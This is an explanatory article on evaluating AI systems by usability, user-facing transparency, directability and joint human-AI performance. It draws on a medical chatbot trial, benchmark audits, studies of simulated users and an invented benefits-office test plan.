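# Evaluating AI systems beyond correct answers: usability, transparency, directability and joint human-AI performance

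## Why correct answers are not enough, and what else is measured

An evaluation of an AI system usually counts how many questions with known answers the system gets right. That count describes the system on its own. In use, a person types the request, reads the reply, decides whether to believe it and acts on it, and any of these steps can go wrong without changing the system's score. Researchers who study how people work with machines therefore measure four other things. Usability is how well particular people can reach their goals with the system. User-facing transparency is how well they can tell, from what the system shows them, what it is doing, why, and whether it is right. Directability is how well they can correct, redirect or stop it. Joint performance is the result that the person and system achieve together.

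### A trial with medical chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how far a system's own score can differ from the result its users get. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two short medical stories each, asking them to imagine the events happening to them at home. In one story, the reader is a 20-year-old student who developed a terrible headache during a night at the cinema. Participants then said what level of care they needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and which medical conditions had led them to that choice. Three doctors had written the ten stories and revised them until they all agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering, and the researchers merged those lists into an answer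 key.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chat window connected to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. One group had OpenAI's GPT-4o, one had Meta's Llama 3, and one had Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the website of the NHS, Britain's public health service. Each group supplied 600 responses. Participants got credit for the conditions question if they named at least one condition in the answer key. The researchers also gave the stories and questions directly to the models.

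| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names a relevant condition at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

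The control group's odds of naming a condition correctly were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in judging the level of care needed. About 43% of all responses on level of care were correct, compared with the 20% expected from blind guessing.

The upper rows of the table show where correct answers were lost. Given the full scenario, the models nearly always named a relevant condition. In conversation with participants, they did so about two-thirds of the time, which suggests that participants left out information the models needed. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition only about half as often as the conversations did. Part of the problem was that the models mixed correct suggestions with incorrect ones. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those were in the answer key. Of the conditions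 participants wrote down, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than the models' suggestions.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each pairing of model and story. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the relevant information, and in 7 of those the participant supplied more later. One participant with the gallstones story never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made errors. In two conversations, the model made a correct suggestion at first but added wrong ones as the participant typed in more detail. In another case, a model gave a participant an incomplete American phone number along with the Australian emergency number.

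In the story, the headache comes from bleeding around the brain. Two participants described it to GPT-4o in very similar words, and both mentioned the stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, reproduces the replies. One participant got advice to treat the headache as a probable migraine, with rest in a dark room and over-the-counter painkillers. The other, who had added that the headache came on suddenly, got an instruction to go to the emergency room. A doctor would ask about sudden onset, but the reply that recommended rest contained no question about it.

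Tests without human participants did not predict the participants' results. The researchers scored the models on 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, covering the same conditions as the stories. Models sometimes scored above 80% on these questions while participants using the same model scored below 20%. The researchers also tried simulated users, with GPT-4o playing the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated users picked the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the rates for human participants. Their results also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 pairings of story and model, all ten runs got the level of care right or all ten got it wrong.

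The simulation overestimated average performance and was also a poor guide to which stories real users struggled with. The researchers fitted a line predicting human scores from simulated scores, story by story. A slope of 1 would mean that a ten-point difference between stories in simulated scores predicted a ten-point difference in human scores. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care and indistinguishable from zero for naming conditions. A developer who relied on the simulation would have expected too high a success rate and looked for problems in the wrong stories.

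The percentages are a poor guide to a chatbot of late 2026, because the data come from August to October 2024 and all three models date from the spring of that year. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but leave open whether their users would gain as much. The participants were also not ill, but were paid £2.25 to read about common conditions. The figures for the models alone come from giving them complete case histories written by three doctors, which hardly ever happens in practice. The way the conversations failed is harder to attribute to the models' age, because a patient can leave out a symptom with any model, though a better one may ask about it.

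### Usability

The usual definition of usability comes from the international standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018). The standard defines it as the extent to which specified users can reach specified goals with a system, in a specified context of use, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely they reach the goals. Efficiency is how much time, effort and money the results took. Satisfaction is how far people's physical, mental and emotional responses to using the system meet their needs and expectations.

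The word "specified" matters because ISO explicitly treats usability as an outcome of use, not an attribute of the product, so the same product can have high usability for one group and low usability for another. A navigation app may suit a driver who enters the address before setting off but be nearly useless to one who has to change it in heavy traffic. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of US experts, describes a study by Beede and colleagues of an AI system that detects eye disease in people with diabetes. The system matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand because of factors in the clinic environment that only fieldwork revealed.

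Satisfaction is the easiest of the three components to measure and also the easiest to overinterpret. In the medical trial, participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had done worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing care.

### Transparency and directability

The other two properties of the interaction, observability and directability, come from aviation and process control, where engineers had automated much of the work by the 1990s and the automation kept surprising operators. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) objected to the habit of blaming such failures on human error. They argued that many of these systems worked only because resourceful people made up for poor feedback from the machines. They asked designers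 to build in both properties from the start. Observability means that users can see what the automation is doing and will do next, and directability means that they can redirect it smoothly when they see a need to step in.

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) included observability and directability in a longer list derived from what people need from one another when they work together. They illustrated observability with airline pilots, who often wondered what the flight computer was doing, why, and what it would do next. They based directability on human teams, whose members can deliberately assess and modify one another's actions as conditions and priorities change. For machines, they recommended policies, which are explicit limits on behavior that a person can tighten or loosen while the system runs,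 without changing its code.

User-facing transparency is similar to observability, but it also requires that the user be able to tell whether the system is right. If a navigation app leaves the motorway and shows the traffic jam ahead, the driver can see the reason for the detour. If it also shows the destination's county, the driver can notice that the route leads to the wrong Newport. We specify "user-facing" because much research on explaining AI serves the engineers who build it, and the National Academies committee found far less that serves the people who use it in practical settings. Participants in the medical trial had little evidence for judging whether the model was right. One or two relied on its tone (it "seemed pretty confident"). Another deliberately held back a piece of information and later used it to test the conditions the model had suggested. This was a clever check, but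 also a sign that the system offered no better one.

Transparency is harder to achieve with agents, AI systems that use tools to take actions over many steps. Instead of a chatbot's single reply, the user may have to judge forty actions, some of which have already taken effect.

In a navigation app, directability is the driver's ability to refuse the toll road, add a stop or cancel the trip. It depends on whether the app's behavior changes in the way the driver wanted. An app that accepts the refusal but then directs the driver back toward the toll road at every junction has poor directability, even though it has the right button.

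In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turned these ideas into a design method for robots. The method starts from interdependence, the relationships that partners rely on to manage what each needs, or could use, from the other. Some needs are hard, meaning the work cannot be done unless they are met. For example, a blind person who cannot navigate a street unaided gets a guide dog. This creates a new need, because the person must be able to tell the dog where to go. Other needs are soft, such as a warning that would help but is not essential. Designers list every subtask, color-code who can perform it and who could help, and use the result to work out what each party must be able to see and influence.

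The resulting requirements fall under three headings. Observability means making relevant aspects of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the task and surroundings, visible to the others. Predictability means acting regularly enough that others can plan around one's actions. Directability means being able to direct others and be directed by them, through commands, suggestions or warnings. Under this definition, a robot that warns its operator is directing the operator. An evaluation of whether users can control an AI system needs to cover only the person's ability to direct the machine.

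Transparency and directability both depend on predictability, though it is not one of the four dimensions. A user who cannot foresee how the system will interpret a request has trouble steering it. The two replies about the headache are an example of this problem, and Bean and colleagues argue that such sensitivity to small changes in wording makes it hard for people to work out how the system behaves.

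### How the dimensions depend on one another

A user cannot correct an error that the system hides. Klein and colleagues describe an aircraft with ice building up on one wing. The autopilot compensates for the uneven lift, but the crew cannot see this until the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct. The crew then takes over late and unprepared. They had full authority over the aircraft all along, but no sign that they needed to use it.

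Seeing an error is of little use to people who cannot correct it. Johnson and colleagues cite a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen in which scientists worked with a robot in a desert. Only the robot could take certain actions, and the scientists had no authority over it in those situations. A better view of the robot would have told them more about what was going wrong, but they still could not have corrected it.

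With both in place, even a layperson can recover from a model's early mistake. In one of the medical conversations, Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, but the participant noticed, redirected the conversation and reached the right conclusion.

The National Academies committee judged that people and AI together will not outperform either alone unless the people can understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time. This is expert opinion, not an experimental result. Designers most easily neglect the need for control to be timely, but even a stop button that works perfectly is of little use to someone who needs two minutes to understand the screen.

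The dimensions can also conflict. Every explanation takes time to read, and every request for confirmation interrupts the user, so more transparency or control can lower efficiency. Klein and colleagues list limiting the effort that coordination takes as one of their ten challenges, and Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. They tell designers to aim for enough observability, predictability and directability to support the work, rather than the maximum.

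Joint performance is the outcome, and usability, transparency and directability help to explain it. The trial's headline figures measure joint performance, but a developer could not have used them to decide whether to work on drawing symptoms out of patients or on presenting fewer and better suggestions. Only the counts of what the models mentioned and the conversations themselves showed that both were needed. Measuring only the other three properties is not enough either, because a system can be pleasant to use, open about its workings and easy to correct, and still leave people no better off than if they had used a search engine.

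### Augmentation, synergy and Hedges' g

Joint performance is a property of a workflow, meaning how a person and a system share a task. A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion may get different results from one who sees the suggestion first, even with the same software. To judge a workflow, an evaluator needs baseline results on the same tasks from the person alone and from the AI alone. The person working alone should still have their usual tools. The medical trial's control group could search the web, and a comparison with people who had no internet would have made the chatbots look more useful than they were.

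A person and an AI system working together achieve augmentation if they do better than the person alone, and synergy if they also do better than the AI alone. Suppose the person alone gets 70 cases in 100 right and the AI alone gets 80. If they get 75 right together, there is augmentation but no synergy, and the AI alone would have made fewer errors. If they get 85, there is also synergy. If they get 65, there is neither, and the person would have done better working alone.

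Whether to require augmentation or synergy depends on the alternatives. If the law or the public requires a human to decide, augmentation is the practical test. If the AI could do the work unaided, a lack of synergy means that human involvement lowers accuracy and needs another justification, such as accountability.

Studies of joint performance use all sorts of units: percentages correct, minutes, dollars of forecasting error. Hedges' g puts them on a common scale so that researchers can pool them. It takes the difference between two averages, divides it by the spread of individual results, and shrinks the answer slightly, because small samples tend to exaggerate it:

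g = (M₁ − M₂) / s × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the standard deviation within the groups (roughly, how far a typical individual is from the group's average) and N is the total number of people. For example, if 20 people average 74 points with an AI system and 20 others average 70 without it, with a standard deviation of 8, the raw ratio is 0.5 and the correction reduces it to 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of about 0.5 means that the average person in the better group scores higher than roughly 69% of the other group.

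Augmentation compares the workflow with the person alone, and synergy compares it with whichever of the person and the AI did better. A positive g means the workflow did better than that baseline. Because g is relative to how much people's scores vary, it doesn't show the practical size of a gain. The same four-point gain would give a g of nearly 1 among people whose scores varied half as much.

### What the standard benchmarks leave out

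Developers mostly compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) examined eleven benchmarks to see how much of the interaction with users they score. These included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods; Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies; and τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests under a company's rules. One of the eleven, JudgeBench, tests language models as graders and served as a control.

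Two trained coders from outside the author team read the benchmarks' papers and documentation and scored each benchmark on eight properties. They gave a 0 if the property was absent, a 1 if it was partly or incidentally present, and a 2 if the benchmark explicitly measured it. They had to support every score above zero with a quotation and page number. The coders worked separately and agreed on 92% of the 88 scores. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.85. The coders settled disagreements by discussion and took the stricter reading in borderline cases.

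One of the eight properties was the user's control over how the system reaches its result. A benchmark scored 2 if it tested whether the user can influence, inspect, constrain or redirect the process, and 1 if the process had some structure, such as tool calls, but the user's control over it was weak or indirect. Only τ-bench scored above 0, with a 1. Another property was whether the benchmark measures how well the system helps a user verify, criticize or understand its output. All eleven scored 0. Several of them include elaborate checking tools, such as language models that explain their grades, but these are meant for the people running the benchmark. The coders later scored five more benchmarks, which all got 0 on both properties.

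The zeros are partly a result of strict scoring. Under the written definitions, a benchmark scores 1 for checking support if its outputs include explanations or a rationale, even if nobody tests whether these help. Two of the five added benchmarks rely heavily on models that write out their reasoning, so a lenient coder might have given them a 1. Vishwarupe and colleagues reject this because they consider such reasoning internal to the model and not an aid for users. No benchmark would have scored 2 under either reading. Their rubric also draws on research on human-computer interaction, including their own, and they concede that a rubric from another tradition would produce a different audit. The sixteen benchmarks are also only part of the literature. There are a number of experiments on explanations, corrections and human-AI teams, but they are not included in the scores developers usually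 use to rank models.

More benchmarks of the model alone would not be enough, because the same model behaves differently in different products. Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine two medical services built on the same model. One answers a question about drug interactions immediately, while the other first asks for the patient's history, medications and allergies. Testing the model alone could not distinguish the two services. The researchers also ran three models under four sets of instructions and had coders rate 180 transcripts without knowing which instructions had produced each one. Instructions to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's average rating for that property from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, but GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under all four sets. A prompt that makes one company's assistant easier to check may therefore do nothing for another's, so each combination of model and instructions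 needs its own test. The ratings reflect only whether coders judged that the text contained help with checking. A test with users would be needed to find out whether that help leads them to catch more mistakes.

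## Planning the evaluation: users, tasks, comparisons and pass marks

Before collecting any data, an evaluator has to decide which version of the system to test, who will use it, on which tasks, what to compare it with, and how big an improvement would be worth having. An evaluator who makes these choices after seeing the results can easily favour the ones that make the system look good, even without meaning to. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the evaluation of advanced AI as having virtually no established standards of best practice, so there is no standard plan to copy.

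In an invented example, a benefits office is thinking of buying an agent that reads a claim form, looks up the claimant's earnings, applies the rules and drafts a decision with reasons. The office tests the agent on 400 past claims with known correct decisions. For each claim, a clerk records an initial decision, sees the agent's draft, then makes the final decision.

### Five decisions to make in advance

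The plan has to specify the exact model, its instructions, tools and settings, and the screen that clerks see. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) made a customer service agent worse by changing settings such as the number of steps it could take, but not its instructions or code. Its success rate fell from 66% in the good configurations to 5% in the degraded ones. If the supplier updates the agent halfway through the office's test, the results will combine two versions, and the version the office buys may differ from both.

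The test users should be people who do the job. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2022), in *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems*, complain that evaluators too often recruit only paid online workers. The choice of users affects the score even on everyday tasks. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people in four countries ask the same agent to handle retail orders. In the United States, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Testing with the first group alone would have missed this gap, and an office that tests an agent only with its keenest clerks takes a similar risk.

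Training has to match what users will get after release. Hoffman and colleagues describe a redesigned workstation for the crews of AWACS radar aircraft. Eighteen operators performed better on it after about five hours of learning and use than on the old workstation, which they had used for hundreds of hours. Few new tools would pass such a hard test. An evaluator who doesn't record the training can't tell whether a poor result came from a bad system or too little training.

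If nobody plans the tasks, most of them will be common and easy. A type of claim that makes up 1% of the caseload will appear about four times in a random sample of 400, too few to show whether the agent gets it wrong half the time. Hoffman and colleagues recommend finding such cases with a premortem, in which the team spends less than an hour listing reasons the project might fail. In a benefits office, the list might include two claimants with the same name, or wages that change every week.

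An evaluation should compare the system with whatever it would replace. Keeping AI out of a comparison group is surprisingly hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI helps people with dangerous chemistry and biology, lists several ways AI gets in: search engines now include AI answers, participants use chatbots after hours, and people who know each other share what they learned. Each of these makes the tested system look less useful than it is. The agent also has to outperform whatever else the office would spend the money on, such as a second clerk to check the hard claims.

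The smallest improvement worth having depends on costs, not on statistics. With enough data, even a trivial gain becomes statistically significant, so Hoffman and colleagues want experts to judge practical significance as well. One stakeholder they interviewed would reject any tool that didn't let people succeed at 85% of key tasks on first use. A simple calculation gives the office its threshold:

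smallest worthwhile gain = added cost per claim / cost of one wrong decision

Suppose the agent costs £8 per claim, and reading its draft takes four minutes of a clerk's time at £30 an hour, or £2. A wrong decision costs £250 to correct. To cover the total of £10 per claim, the agent has to produce 10/250 = 0.04 more correct decisions per claim, which is 4 in every 100, or 16 in the whole test. This counts only the office's costs, and a smaller gain would be enough if it also counted the hardship that wrong decisions cause claimants.

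Hoffman and colleagues also recommend small studies, arguing that if ten participants show no clear gain, something is very wrong with the design. That may be true of a tool meant to transform a job, but a study of ten clerks could easily miss a gain of 4 in 100.

### Three tiers of testing

Testing with real users is expensive, so it makes sense to eliminate bad systems first. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose three tiers of testing. Tests of the AI alone are fast and cheap, and they screen for basic capability. Surrogates, which are cheap stand-ins for tests of human-AI teams, let developers try out different ways for people and AI to work together. Tests with real participants are for systems close to deployment, or for finding out how well teams perform in a new field.

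The benefits office could first run the agent by itself, then with simulated clerks, and only then with its own staff. The first two rounds should use claims other than the 400 test claims, because those would no longer be a valid test if the supplier had tuned the agent on them.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the field should give much more attention to human-AI teams. Most benchmarks compare an AI alone with a person alone, and researchers treat a problem as solved when the AI does better. Because developers improve what benchmarks measure, these comparisons push them toward replacing people, which may lower wages and increase inequality. The comparisons also give developers little reason to build systems that ask good questions or admit uncertainty. The paper cites Bansal and colleagues, who showed that making an AI as accurate as possible can make the team perform worse, because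 people struggle to predict a more complex model.

The medical trial supports the argument about measurement. The argument about jobs is weaker, because people can lose their jobs even when their team scores well. For example, if an agent lets each clerk decide twice as many claims, the office may need half as many clerks.

The most obvious objection is that testing with people is expensive and slow, because researchers have to obtain ethical approval, recruit participants and wait for them to finish. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the field can share platforms and crowdsource the work, as the LMArena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena) does. But voting on LMArena takes no training and needs no answer key, whereas testing an agent with clerks requires both. The tiers are a better answer, since the office needs its clerks only for an agent that has passed the cheaper rounds.

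Another objection is that this is "just HCI", and that AI researchers should borrow the methods human-computer interaction researchers already use to study people using software. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those methods rely on questionnaires, trained observers and participants who think aloud, none of which would work for a leaderboard with hundreds of remote submissions. A leaderboard would need simpler measures, such as signals from usage logs, and someone would first have to show that these track the same things. This is a fair answer for leaderboards, but an office with one agent and twenty clerks can hand out questionnaires and seat an observer beside each desk, so most of the methods it needs already exist.

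Kulveit and colleagues also accept that differences between people make results noisy. They recommend established remedies, such as comparing each person with themselves, and point out that skill at working with AI is especially important to measure.

### What simulated users can and cannot replace

The most common surrogate is the simulated user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how realistic simulated users are on τ-bench, where a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

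The simulators were easier for the agent to deal with than people were. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulators tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, so the agent didn't have to ask. They were also less likely to accuse the agent. GPT-5.1 rated the agent in these conversations as much more humanlike than the participants did, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded.

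Simulated users can make an agent look worse as well as better than it does with real people. Seshadri and colleagues sorted 18 retail tasks into six difficulty levels by how often a GPT-4o agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

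Part of the first gap is probably luck, since some tasks that fail five times in a row will do better on the next try. Luck doesn't explain the second gap well, because tasks chosen for a 60% success rate should move toward the average for all retail tasks, about 68%, rather than drop to 39%. But there were only three tasks at each level, so the exact figures are uncertain.

To summarize the mismatch, the researchers took the difference between human and simulated success at each level and averaged it, weighting each level by its share of the human attempts:

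average gap = Σ wᵢ × |humanᵢ − simulatedᵢ|

The gap was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the simulation was least accurate for the people the agent served worst. The same agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks also depended on the simulator. It was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

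Simulated users are better at ranking systems than at predicting how well each will do. The most favorable evidence comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which collected 909 conversations between people and AI assistants for math tutoring or writing documents, then had GPT-4o imitate the users. Giving GPT-4o a detailed profile of each user's knowledge and style raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. The simulation cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation, but the profiles were extracted from the real conversations, so someone had to pay for human users first.

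Averages can also hide large errors about individuals. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people compare four chatbots and had GPT-4o simulate each person. The simulated users put the four models in the same overall order as the people did, but identified a person's favorite only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings matched their rankings 68.8% of the time. People showed only a slight preference for the model shown last, while the simulated users ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last in 7.2%, so an evaluator who used them without shuffling the order would mostly be measuring position.

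Rankings are least reliable when the systems are close. Bodhwani and colleagues had an AI judge score conversations between simulated customers and 25 agents. The judge's ranking correlated at 0.94 with a ranking by task success. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than ten points, the judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time. Buyers often have to choose between agents this close. Both rankings also came from simulated conversations, so the study can't show that real customers would have produced the same order.

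Making simulators more realistic has proved difficult. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a new prompt based on what they had learned about people, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Training on real conversations is more promising. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on about 88,000 technical support chats. Volunteers found its conversations almost as realistic as real ones, although a program trained to tell the two apart was right 97.7% of the time.

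A simulated user that lowers an assistant's score may be exposing real weaknesses or behaving unrealistically. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that models trained to act as users substantially lower assistants' apparent performance, and treats this as a sign that the models expose hidden weaknesses. But all four specialized simulators that Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested brought the agent's success below its level with human users. The researchers blame the simulators' trouble following instructions; one simulator, for example, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

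A high quality score is only limited evidence that a user simulator is sound. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) sabotaged a simulator in ten ways, for example by telling it to approve broken work, and checked whether four published grading methods detected the faults. Two methods detected six of the ten, one detected five and one detected none. All four missed a simulator that favored a particular agent. The researchers' own method detected all ten, but they had designed it in response to what the others missed.

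Simulated users are still good for finding faults that don't depend much on how people behave, and for telling strong agents from weak ones. The benefits office could use simulated clerks to send each agent thousands of corrections overnight, and reject any agent that often ignores them. The office shouldn't use simulated clerks to find out whether real clerks notice wrong drafts. Kulveit and colleagues warn that simulated users probably understate fatigue, bias and the variety of real users, and the simulated patients in the medical trial also did better and varied less than people.

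For claims about real users, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking and main conclusions hold.

### Choosing measures to suit the collaboration

*Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Fragiadakis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) offers a decision tree for choosing measures, which distinguishes three kinds of collaboration by who does what. If the AI leads and people rarely step in, the tree emphasizes efficiency and how the AI handles uncertainty. If a person keeps the authority to decide, as in the benefits office, it emphasizes clear communication, usability and satisfaction. If the two share decisions and adapt to each other, it emphasizes adaptability and how they divide the work.

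The tree is a useful checklist, but its designers acknowledge that nobody had tested it in practice when they published it. Some of its measures need clearer definitions before use. For example, "error reduction rate" refers in one place to the errors that people avoid thanks to the AI, and in another to the AI's errors that people correct. An office could do well on one and badly on the other.

The emphasis on satisfaction is also risky for an office whose main concern is making the right decisions. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate 150 customer service conversations without knowing whether each task had succeeded. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, almost the same as the overall failure rate of 57.3%.

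Kulveit and colleagues build on the tree with four types of collaboration, which are easier to match to a job:

| Type of collaboration | Example | What to measure first |
|---|---|---|
| Working together in real time | Programming as a pair | Smooth turn-taking, unbroken concentration |
| Drafting for later revision | AI writes a document, a person edits it | Gain in quality, ease of revision |
| Decision support | AI recommends, a person decides | Whether trust matches reliability, whether people overrule the right recommendations, sense of control |
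| Oversight | AI decides, a person supervises | Share of errors caught, how long attention lasts |

The benefits office is a case of decision support. Because the agent takes many steps before the clerk sees anything, the office should also measure the share of errors caught, which is listed in the last row.

### The benefits office's plan

The office writes its decisions on one page before the test begins. All the details and figures are invented.

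| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| System | One fixed version of the agent, its instructions and its screen; no updates during the test |
| Users | 20 clerks, half with under two years' experience; none has seen the claims before |
| Training | Half a day and ten practice claims |
| Tasks | 400 past claims, 20 per clerk; 300 routine and 100 hard, the same mix as the caseload |
| Right decisions | Two senior officers judge each claim separately; a third settles disagreements |
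| Comparisons | The clerk's first decision, made with the usual tools, and the agent's draft |
| Extra exercises | Each clerk checks 5 more drafts, 3 of them with a planted error, requests 3 corrections and stops the agent once |

| Dimension | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | Claims completed without help | At least 380 of 400 |
| Usability | Average time from opening the draft to the final decision | At most 4 minutes |
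| Usability | System Usability Scale, a ten-statement questionnaire scored from 0 to 100 | Average of at least 70 |
| Transparency | Planted errors found | At least 48 of 60 |
| Transparency | False trust: wrong drafts as a share of those accepted | At most 10% |
| Directability | Corrections made exactly as requested, with nothing else changed | At least 54 of 60 |
| Directability | Stop commands that work within 5 seconds | 20 of 20 |
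| Joint performance | Right final decisions compared with right first decisions | At least 16 more |
| Joint performance | The same comparison on the 100 hard claims | No fewer |

The office puts the planted errors in separate drafts so that they don't distort the agent's measured accuracy on the 400 claims. A draft counts as accepted if the clerk's final decision matches it. The office's last audit found one decision in five wrong, so the office allows at most one in ten to be wrong among accepted drafts. It requires augmentation but not synergy, because the law requires a clerk to decide. It will still report the agent's solo score.

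Because clerks decide each claim before they see the draft, this workflow can't save them any time, so the agent is worth its cost only if it improves their decisions. An office that wanted speed would have to test a different workflow, in which clerks start from the draft. It couldn't assume that they would catch as many errors that way.

The pass marks also depend on one another. If clerks spend ten minutes on each draft rather than four, the added cost rises from £10 to £13 per claim, and the agent needs to produce about 21 extra correct decisions instead of 16 to cover that cost.

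## Measuring usability

In a usability test, an evaluator watches people try to do real tasks with a system and records how far they get, how long they take and what goes wrong. The method is decades older than chatbots, but AI systems complicate it. The same request can produce different results. An empty text box gives users few clues about what the system can do. Checking a result can take longer than doing the work by hand.

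### Watching people work

Each task should state a goal and let the participant work out the steps. For example, a clerk told to "decide this claim" has to work out what to ask the agent and when to stop. If the instructions named the buttons to use, the test would not show whether the clerk had trouble finding them.

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, based their tasks on what companies advertise. They reviewed 102 products marketed as AI agents and found that companies promised agents that would operate other software for the user, produce things such as slides or apps, or research and recommend. They chose one task for each of these three promises. Participants planned a three-day holiday, made slides for a ten-minute talk, or worked out how best to spend $2,000 on their own development. The tasks had to be familiar, fit into 20 minutes, and matter enough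 that participants would judge the result critically.

Thirty-one people took part in one-hour video calls. Each completed two assignments using Manus or OpenAI's Operator, agents that can browse the web and control a computer. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had used an agent. They thought aloud, describing what they were doing and thinking as they worked. The interviewer occasionally asked what they thought was happening, what they expected next and how well the agent was doing. The interviewer didn't answer questions about the interface unless it seemed broken, because a hint would have removed the problem the test was meant to find.

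Most participants more or less completed their tasks, which the researchers had checked were easy enough. But five barriers kept appearing:

- **Wrong expectations.** Many participants didn't know what the agent could do or how much to tell it. Some typed only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole job. When Operator asked people to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides, some thought they had to make the slides themselves. "You're throwing the job back at me," one complained.
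- **Unearned trust.** The agents needed passwords that some people didn't want to hand over, and planned trips without asking about preferences such as one bed or two.
- **One style of collaboration.** Some people wanted to shape every slide and others wanted a finished deck, but the agents mostly assumed the latter. Several participants thought that starting again would be quicker than getting a draft corrected.
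- **Too much to read.** Progress logs buried the important steps among routine ones.
- **Poor self-assessment.** The agents often didn't recognize that they were stuck. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator usually froze without an error message, and many people didn't realize that anything had failed.

The study had no comparison group working by hand or with a chatbot, so it can't show whether the agents helped people overall despite these barriers. OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT, and newer agents may well get stuck less often. Shome and colleagues expect some of the barriers to shrink as users and models improve, but argue that people will still have to delegate, supervise and recover from mistakes.

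Talking also slows people down, so think-aloud sessions are a poor source of timings. The benefits office could ask a few clerks to think aloud on their practice claims and let everyone work through the 400 test claims in silence.

### Completion, time, attempts and errors

Completion rate is the share of tasks that people finish without help. With ordinary software, finishing usually means the booking went through or the file was saved. A user of an AI system can finish with a wrong answer, so the evaluator should count tasks that users consider finished separately from tasks with correct results.

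Small tests give only rough completion rates. If 16 of 20 people complete a task, the rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The benefits office's test has 400 claims, but only 20 clerks, who handle 20 claims each. Its pass mark of 380 allows 20 failures, and a single clerk who couldn't work the agent at all would account for all of them. The office should look at the results for each clerk as well as the total.

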